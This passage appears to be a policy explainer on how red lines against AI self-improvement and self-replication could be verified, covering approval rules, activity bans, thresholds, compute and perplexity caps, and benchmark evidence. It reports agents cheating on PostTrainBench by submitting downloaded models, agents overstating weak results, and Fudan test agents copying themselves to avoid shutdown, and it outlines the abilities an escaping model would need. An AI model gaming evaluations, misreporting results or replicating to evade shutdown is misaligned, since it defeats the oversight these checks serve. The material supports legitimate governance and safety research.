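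It is harder to tell whether approvers scrutinize the requests they sign. An inspector could pick jobs at random and ask the approvers to explain them, or count how often each approver has refused a request. Someone who has signed thousands of requests and never refused one is probably approving them as a formality. Anthropic says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, so it must either add reviewers or have them read less closely.

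In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. He calls this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable. Evaluators working beside the approvers could see whether they read what they sign.

Some experts think governments and companies will probably cite national security and the need to win the AI race to argue that superficial human oversight is enough. This view comes from the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and law, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session, though not every participant agreed with every point.

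For now, an approval rule would change little. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The rule would begin to matter when a company wanted to remove people from those decisions.

### Forbidding particular activities

Governments could instead list things that developers must not let an AI system do. Some participants in London wanted an outright ban on "autonomous real-time updating of model weights" and on online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights as new data arrives. They also wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. An inspector would check which accounts can write to the weight files and whether an AI agent controls any of those accounts.

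The ban on online learning is specific, but it targets the wrong thing. Some spam filters and advertising systems learn this way, and nobody fears that they will build a superintelligence. But a company whose agents trained a complete successor every night and switched to it each morning could say that it never updated a model in real time.

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) in two steps to separate it from routine development. First, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable". Then the improved version makes further improvements. Under this definition, an AI-written speed-up of the training code is routine unless the resulting model makes the next round of improvements. An inspector would therefore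 need records covering at least two generations of models, showing which model did what work on which successor.

The definition suits a verifier better than the Beijing sentence because it exempts most one-off changes. But "meaningfully" is no more exact than "significantly" in the Global Call's example. Companies already use each model to help build the next, so the difference between routine development and RSI depends on how much of the work the AI does, and the definition gives no figure for that. IST expects RSI to arrive through compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough, and says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

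In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for IST, Jackson asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This question is useful because a model that is harmless as a coding assistant can be dangerous when it has unattended access to a training cluster.

A Chinese proposal from July 2026 grades configurations in this way. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a business news site whose title means "When AI starts building itself", has five tiers:

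- Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
- Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
- A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure gets restricted resources and compulsory outside tests.
- A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audit.
- Full RSI without supervision is banned in principle, and any experiment with it needs a joint international assessment.

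The article adds that developers should split up evaluation so that no system completes the whole loop by itself. Salvaggio raises the same concern about the score. An inspector can check for this split by finding out which program or person decided that a new model was better. The boundary between the third and fourth tiers is much harder to check, because "most of the research" again depends on someone's estimate.

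### Setting a capability threshold

A threshold rule applies according to how well a model does AI research, regardless of how the developer uses it. If the model scores above a certain level, the developer has to stop or add safeguards. An inspector would need an agreed set of tests and access to the strongest internal model, since the public one may be months behind.

AI companies already have thresholds like this. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its most serious level at AI delivering a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy that year had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The two are hard to combine in one rule because the first is a result and the second is a skill. An inspector could confirm the result only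 after months of very fast progress, but a test could find the skill before that progress happened, provided people agreed on what an entry-level researcher does.

That agreement may be difficult to reach. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that scientists had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The scientists then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for the experiments but failed badly at the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that were obviously fruitless. The same models could therefore score above a threshold on a test of engineering but far below it on a test of research judgement.

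A rule could instead measure the speed of progress, but those measurements are also uncertain. METR's analyses of Anthropic gave speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the law had set the limit at a doubling, whether Anthropic exceeded it would have depended on the method used.

Participants in London raised the more basic problem that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any threshold will look arbitrary. They still recommended thresholds that would automatically trigger stricter rules, but left the figures for later. In the meantime, they wanted regulators to measure whether companies follow their own policies. This is easier to agree on, but a company can avoid a breach by rewriting its policy.

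Laws could take the choice away from companies. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published the same month, would make the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main body for measuring RSI, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under either proposal a public body could apply the same test to every company, but the United States would still have to persuade other countries to adopt it.

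### Capping compute or the pace of progress

A cap limits the inputs or the speed of AI development, so inspectors don't need to determine who did the work. The simplest cap forbids any training run above a certain number of operations, which inspectors would check by counting chips and hours.

Such a cap can easily miss its target. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

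*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes a speed limit to prevent full RSI, as one of its five principles. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help with AI research. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

An inspector could check the wait by comparing the date training ended with the date the model first did research work. A company could manipulate or dispute the first date, because developers save many versions of a model during training and often follow it with post-training. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait begins "after training each model that advances the frontier", which, read literally, does not cover a half-trained version. The wait also applies only to research meant to improve future models' capabilities, so an inspector would have to separate that from safety research, which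 often uses the same code.

Even full compliance may not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, less than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The exact figures depend on one speculative forecast, but this explanation is convincing.

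In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate as to be almost beyond comment. He has compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. His criticism of the length is fair, but a wait is still one of the few proposals that governments could lengthen later without rewriting the rule or retraining the inspectors.

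### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a different measure for a cap. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

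loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the predictor's quality is what should be tracked. Under this proposal, companies would adopt common limits on perplexity and other measures. They would cross each limit only after improving their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour by an agreed amount. The test is attractive for verification because it takes little effort. An inspector with access to the pretrained model could run a secret text through it and read off one number.

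A limit on perplexity would also capture gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap does not. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus making this point. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a developer who achieved a lower perplexity with fewer chips would still reach the perplexity limit.

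Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it covers only pretraining. It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

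OpenAI's data support the first objection. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If governments had frozen perplexity slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could probably have made most of those three years' progress legally.

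In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how fast capability would still improve under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, and it could be too low if they put all their effort into post-training once pretraining was capped.

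Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Inspectors could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.5 for both. Agreeing on the text would be harder, because a model does better on material that resembles its training data, and a company that learned which text the inspectors used could train on it.

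Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but weaker reasons to leave it out, because Pachocki proposed it alongside other measures and no other measure is as quick to check.

### Five activities under the four rules

The four rules are easier to compare on concrete cases. The table uses a simple version of each:

- **Approval:** a named person must approve any job in which an AI system changes a model or its own software.
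- **Activity ban:** no AI system may change its own weights or software, or train a successor, without a person deciding between one round and the next.
- **Threshold:** a model above a set score on AI research tests may do no AI research until an independent body accepts the developer's safeguards.
- **Cap:** no training run may exceed 10^26 operations, and a new frontier model may do no AI research for 60 days.

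| Activity | Approval | Activity ban | Threshold | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes training code and a person reviews it | Allowed; the review is the approval | Allowed | Forbidden above the score, despite the review: **too much** | Allowed, except during the 60 days |
| A developer trains a model on AI-generated data | Allowed, though nobody can read all the data | Allowed if a person starts each round | Forbidden if the model that wrote the data is above the score: **too much** | Allowed below 10^26 |
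| An agent tunes a small open model overnight | Forbidden for a hobbyist who files no approval: **too much** | Forbidden only if the agent runs on the model it tunes | Allowed if the agent's model is below the score | Allowed, however often people repeat it: **too little** |
| An agent rewrites its own software | Forbidden without approval, even for a trivial edit: **too much** | Forbidden, even for a trivial edit: **too much** | Allowed if the model passed before the edit: **too little** | Allowed, as no training takes place: **too little** |
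| AI runs a project that trains a successor | Allowed after one signature: **too little** | Forbidden | Forbidden if the tests found the ability | Allowed below 10^26, once the 60 days are over: **too little** |

Two of the four rules allow the last activity, the one the Beijing scientists most clearly wanted to prevent. The threshold stops it if the tests work, but it also stops models from writing code that people review, because it depends on the model's skill and not on whether the model is supervised.

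The activity ban does best, and a drafter could repair its main faults. The ban could let agents edit their notes and tools as long as they cannot change their own permissions, logs or scoring. In the overnight case, two models could get around the ban by taking turns tuning each other, since neither would change itself. Treating all the models in one project as a single system would close this loophole.

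An approval rule could have almost the same effect if each new generation needed fresh approval. Both rules would then require a person to examine each successor and approve it before it starts work on the next model.

### Which rule is workable

The World Economic Forum article gives three criteria for an effective red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be a severe harm that society plainly rejects, and the line should apply equally across contexts, countries and times. The experts in London used clear definitions, technical measurement and political feasibility as their criteria.

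Compute caps are easy to measure but do badly on the rest of the Forum's criteria. Danger does not jump at 10^26 operations, and as algorithms improve, the same cap allows ever more capable models. A threshold on the ability to do AI research has a similar weakness, because companies openly sell that ability and few people would call it a severe harm in itself. An approval rule is politically the easiest, because leaders in both Washington and Beijing often speak of human control, but a signature is a poor measure of whether anyone was in control.

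Of the four, only the activity ban comes close to meeting all three of the Forum's criteria, provided it is narrowed to AI systems that build and deploy their own successors without a human decision in between. Inspectors can check records for definite events, such as the start of a training run and the new model's first research job. Most people would probably find the act unacceptable, and its definition stays the same as chips and algorithms improve. Yet the Forum's list of possible red lines includes self-replication but not self-improvement, even though Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, contributed to the article.

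The ban is weaker on the London criteria. Inspectors can find those events only where they have access to the records, and a ban in one country leaves the others free to go ahead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The London participants also thought that the US and China would have to coordinate before there could be any universal red line on loss of control, and that this coordination would be hard to secure.

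## Estimating how much compute self-improvement needs

To enforce a ban on AI systems building their own successors, inspectors would need to know how large a site to look for, which depends on what kind of model the AI is building. An AI system can already improve a modest model, such as a small one that anyone can download, with a handful of chips. Producing a model more capable than any in existence takes far more, though experts disagree about how much more and how fast the amount is falling. Anyone who treats the two cases alike will either overreact to a hobbyist's small training run or rely too heavily on counting chips at large data centres.

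### From chips to operations

Take again a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, which roughly describes Nvidia's H100. A single server holds eight of them. Over 30 days the server delivers

8 × 30 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations,

and a thousand chips deliver about 10^24. For comparison, Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. The costs in the table assume that an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, the range used by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*.

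| Hardware and time | Operations | Rental cost | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip, 10 hours | 1.4 × 10^19 | $25–30 | 1 part in 7 million |
| 8 chips, 30 days | 8 × 10^21 | $14,000–17,000 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 1,000 chips, 30 days | 10^24 | about $2 million | 1 part in 100 |
| 100,000 chips, 29 days | 10^26 | $170–210 million | All of it |

The single server would need about a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations, and the thousand chips would need nearly eight.

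### Agents that train small models

PostTrainBench, published in March 2026, measures how well an AI agent can post-train another model by itself. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and asked it to raise the model's score on a test. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data, starter code or advice from the researchers. The agents could use any method except training on the test questions or substituting a different model.

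Four models averaged 7.5% across seven tests before post-training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this average to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1%.

In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a small Google model for a programming test. The first training job, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file and trained the model again. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3%, and the calls to Claude cost $4.62.

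The averages somewhat overstate the agents' ability. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models scored 18.1%, so part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On graduate-level science questions, most of the agent-trained models still did worse than random guessing. The agents did best at teaching narrow skills. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at everything else. With ten hours on one chip, an agent can evidently train a model to do a narrow task well, but can't produce a good general model.

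Scores have risen quickly since then. A stricter version of the benchmark came out in July after some agents cheated, for instance by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Claude Fable 5 has scored 41.8% on the benchmark, according to *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Locus, agent software from the start-up Intology, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 34.1% to 44.7% without changing the model.

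Intology also ran Locus without the ten-hour limit. With more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, Locus scored 51.6% and overtook the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four models. That much time is about 70% of what the eight-chip server provides in a month and costs some $10,000 to $12,000 at the same rental prices. The comparison still favours Locus, because Locus trained a separate specialist model for each test, while the official version is a single general model.

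These figures exclude the compute used to run the agents. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so someone hiding from inspectors would prefer an agent that runs on their own chips.

In November 2026, Gao, Yu and colleagues showed in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* that a small open model can learn to post-train language models. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks and recorded frontier models attempting them. They then trained two open Qwen models on 324 sessions in which the agent had avoided common mistakes and improved its target. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's in the same set-up. It has 35 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it fits on a single H100.

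Selecting the recordings carefully raised the model's score a lot, and compute alone would not have had the same effect. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the same model scored 53% after training on sessions that had passed both checks, but 31% when the researchers applied only one of the checks and 26% when they applied only the other.

Gao and colleagues did not have their model train its own successor, although they plan to. They also downloaded useful datasets for the agents in advance, and the models the agents improved were much smaller than the 35-billion-parameter agent. Still, an unsupervised server could now hold both the agent doing the research and the model it is training.

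### Systems that rewrite their own code or data

Two experiments from 2025 are still the usual examples of self-improvement, though later work has overtaken both. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by Zhang and colleagues in May 2025, describes a coding agent that edits its own software. The system runs each new version on a set of programming tests, archives the versions that still work, and picks from the archive which ones to edit further. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate at fixing real software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in calls to a commercial model.

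The weights never changed, so there was no training for an inspector to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that parts of the search process also stayed fixed. A follow-up project, Hyperagents, has since made the improvement procedure itself editable. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports that by early 2026 several leading systems had passed 85% on a vetted version of the same bug-fixing test.

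SEAL, which researchers at MIT described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, June 2025), changes a model's weights. A model with 7 billion parameters reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. Afterwards it answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 46.3% after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. Trying out one set of notes took less than a minute. But as the model trained on new passages, it forgot some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

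A year later, a system could run the whole post-training process for weeks. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how it put a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model through four rounds without human intervention. The resulting model ranked eighth of about 4,000 in a public reasoning contest, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. The system also detected that its own measure of progress no longer matched outside results in its weakest subject, which a careless researcher could easily have missed.

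Anthropic's agents have also made small open models safer. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reported that agents had reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As in Anthropic's April experiment, the agents had a numerical score to raise or lower. The same method would work to make a fault worse.

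All the experiments that changed weights began with a model that someone else had pretrained. No small model in them kept improving over successive rounds until it rivalled the best models. The experiments do show that useful self-improvement can run on one server, and sometimes on one chip.

### The size of a frontier training run

Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that cites a clarification from the company. backslashN considered this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would allow better training methods to be published, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, more clusters are large enough to need watching.

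The worry is partly justified, and the disclosure is a good reason to set thresholds lower than 10^26 operations. But it does not mean that a rented server can produce a frontier model. Performing 10^26 operations takes 100,000 chips running for a month. A model that needed only a tenth of that would still take 10,000 chips running for a month, far more than an office would hold.

Anthropic's strongest models may also have taken more compute. A reply to the post points out that the company's statement covers only most of its 2026 releases, so the largest ones could have exceeded 10^26. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

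The final training run also uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. If a company tests 500 ideas, each in an experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the final run, the experiments together use five times as much compute as that run. A rival that learned the successful training method could skip most of these experiments, so copying a frontier model can take much less compute than advancing beyond it.

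Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore want to limit research compute as a whole. AI companies would disclose how they divide their chip time, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their sample disclosure, 64% of chip time goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The estimate depends on research slowing substantially when it has fewer chips.

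A limit like this needs a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer one that treats work using very little compute as negligible. This sensibly keeps paperwork manageable for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but some work that uses very little compute has a large effect. For example, Locus added more than ten points to Opus 5's PostTrainBench score through agent software alone, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any training.

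### Whether chips or ideas hold research back

The argument that compute is the bottleneck starts from how much compute it takes to test an idea. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and some of the best methods help only at large scale. A laboratory with few chips could not use such a method and might not even recognise its value.

Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another tenfold gain.

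Most of the missing gain came from switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. Allowing for this, the researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain. They concluded that algorithmic progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each word might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The eight-chip server can perform a run of 10^20 in about nine hours. Its owner would see only the small saving and might well discard the idea.

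This bears on whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a ratio,

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If *r* is above 1, research speeds itself up faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it is below 1, progress gradually stalls. In the past, companies added chips while improving their algorithms, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger runs. Estimates of *r* from that period will therefore be too high if the number of chips stays fixed.

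Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. Suppose a 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3 times. If the 2026 algorithms were run with only the 2025 budget of 10^25, and the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain would be 2.5 times. That reduction is not nearly enough by itself to rule out an explosion.

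Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and has asked them to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right. Even if it is, the argument applies to a company that already has a large stock of chips and keeps it. It applies much less to someone whose experiments never exceed 10^22 operations.

The rival view is that better algorithms now matter more than extra chips. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Estimates of the rate of that progress have also risen. Lermen cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, put the gain at about sixfold a year, or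 a halving every four to five months.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years, within reach of a thousand chips running for a month. At 2.8 times a year, reaching that point would take almost four and a half years. Both calculations assume that the gains carry over to smaller runs, which Gundlach and colleagues' results call into question. The calculations also only cover matching today's best model, and the best models will probably have improved by then.

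Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both points can be true, because a company can use a huge number of chips to find an algorithm that then lets it train each model with little compute. Anthropic wrote in June that the present trend leads to an AI able to develop its own successor "given enough compute".

The strongest evidence against a hard compute limit comes from METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of a doubling in the pace of improvement. Additional AI labour could not have had this effect if scarce compute had been the company's only constraint. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the finding means Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That threshold requires capabilities to advance at twice the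 fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation rather than extra chips.

Anthropic's agents, however, could test their ideas on a frontier company's chips. On a single server, the same agents would soon run out of experiments they had enough compute to run. Lermen's simple model of the feedback loop also leaves out this limit. It makes the rate of improvement proportional to current ability, which gives exponential growth, but it assumes that automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data and a shortage of hardware.

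On balance, compute and ideas seem to complement each other at the frontier. A leading company can make faster progress with the same chips if it has better AI researchers. A small hidden laboratory would be limited by compute much sooner, unless someone else published the methods it needed.

### Papers that the original authors rejected

Extra compute helps only researchers who know how to use it. In a summer 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had more compute than they needed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 was given six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments on rented chips. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

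Both AI-written papers were rejected, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed research directions similar to the human authors', but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents also received dozens of rounds of automated reviews, none of which recommended accepting either paper. The reviews raised many of the complaints that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

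The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Both developers have since released stronger models. Even so, a larger compute budget would not have made these agents succeed, because they left much of their existing budget unused.

Better judgement can also reduce the compute a project needs. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, every model had ten hours for each PostTrainBench task. GPT-5.4 made 586 training attempts, of which 19% helped, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash finished ten points higher with 202 attempts, of which 49% helped. An estimate of how many chips self-improvement needs therefore depends on which AI does the research, and could fall suddenly when a model with better judgement comes out.

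### Starting from a downloaded model

Open weights let a small group skip the most expensive step. The Qwen team at Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so for the version with 4 billion parameters,

6 × 4 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^13 ≈ 9 × 10^23 operations.

The eight-chip server would need more than eight years to do that, but anyone can download the result in minutes and spend the whole month on post-training.

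Much better open-weight models are also available. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used general benchmark scores, but the lag varies by skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Both comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models, which are further ahead.

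The most important skill for self-improvement is training other models. On the stricter version of PostTrainBench, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, scored 32.0%, compared with 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41.8% for Claude Fable 5. A group that wanted to run its own automated researcher could therefore download a fairly good one.

Large models are harder to modify than small ones, mainly because they need more memory. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a server with eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The standard way of adjusting all the weights needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.4 terabytes, which takes around 80 H100s. Other methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which needs less memory and can be done on far fewer chips.

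Thomson Reuters, which is not a frontier AI developer, substantially improved Qwen3.5-397B and a smaller Qwen model across a range of tasks. The project took three months from the first experiments, including data collection and safety tests, and the company expects later rounds to be much quicker. People ran the project, but AI agents can already do much of this work on smaller models.

As long as the leading companies keep improving their models, a group that starts from a downloaded model has to improve it faster than they do to overtake them. If an agreement froze the frontier, the group would only have to close a gap of months. It would have less help, because there would be no new frontier models whose outputs it could copy, as Gao and colleagues did. Catching up might still require large experiments. If post-training alone were enough, it might take tens or hundreds of chips, far fewer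 than the 100,000 needed for a month-long run of 10^26 operations.

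## Testing whether a model can copy or improve itself

Counting a site's chips shows the most training it could do, but not whether the AI there is good enough to run the research or to escape. Inspectors would have to test the model to find out. A threshold rule depends entirely on such tests. Checking compliance with the Beijing sentence would also require them, because it forbids AI systems that are "able to" copy or improve themselves.

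### What a test result can prove

A tester gives the model a task, such as starting a working copy of itself on another computer, and chooses which tools it may use, how long it has and how many attempts it gets. A pass mark defines what counts as success and how often the model must succeed. A model that reaches the mark has the ability, at least under those conditions. Falling short is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

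These tests are weak partly because a small number of failures can't rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row in about 6% of tests (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056), so ten failures can't rule out a 25% success rate with the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% rate could matter, because companies run thousands of copies of a model and each copy could try.

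### The Fudan study

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed one of the red lines. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters. Each model ran as an agent with command-line access. The researchers told it to replicate itself on the same machine and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate copy running that could do the same things as the original. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

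Neither model ever refused. Some failures were crude, and in one trial the agent shut down the program running its own model.

OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of replication risk for stronger models that year. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' method, but they changed the agent software so that the model planned three steps ahead and wrote down what it still lacked. They used open models because a copied agent that relied on a closed model would stop working as soon as the company turned off its server.

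The test covered only part of what an escaping AI would have to do. The weights were already in the agent's working folder, and the machine had enough chips for two copies, so the agent did not have to steal the weights, pay for computing power or avoid detection. In a further experiment, the agents copied themselves to avoid being shut down, but only because the researchers had added code with instructions to do so.

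The Fudan group argued in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), that earlier tests had covered only subtasks, while theirs ran from the instruction to a working copy. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), uses a stricter definition of the full task, which includes acquiring resources and evading detection. The reviewers judged the Fudan group's evidence for autonomous replication "weakly plausible".

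Fudan's claim is correct if the red line is just the ability to start a second copy, and the Beijing sentence is broad enough to be read that way. But the main worry about replication is a copy that nobody can find or switch off, and the Fudan copies were on the researchers' own machines.

### RepliBench and the tests of 2026

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, covers more of the problem but tests each part separately. The institute identified four abilities that an escaping model would need: obtaining its own weights, setting them up on new computers, getting money or computing power, and keeping the copies running outside human control. It measured these with 20 families of tasks in a sealed environment, using simulated banks and cloud providers where it could.

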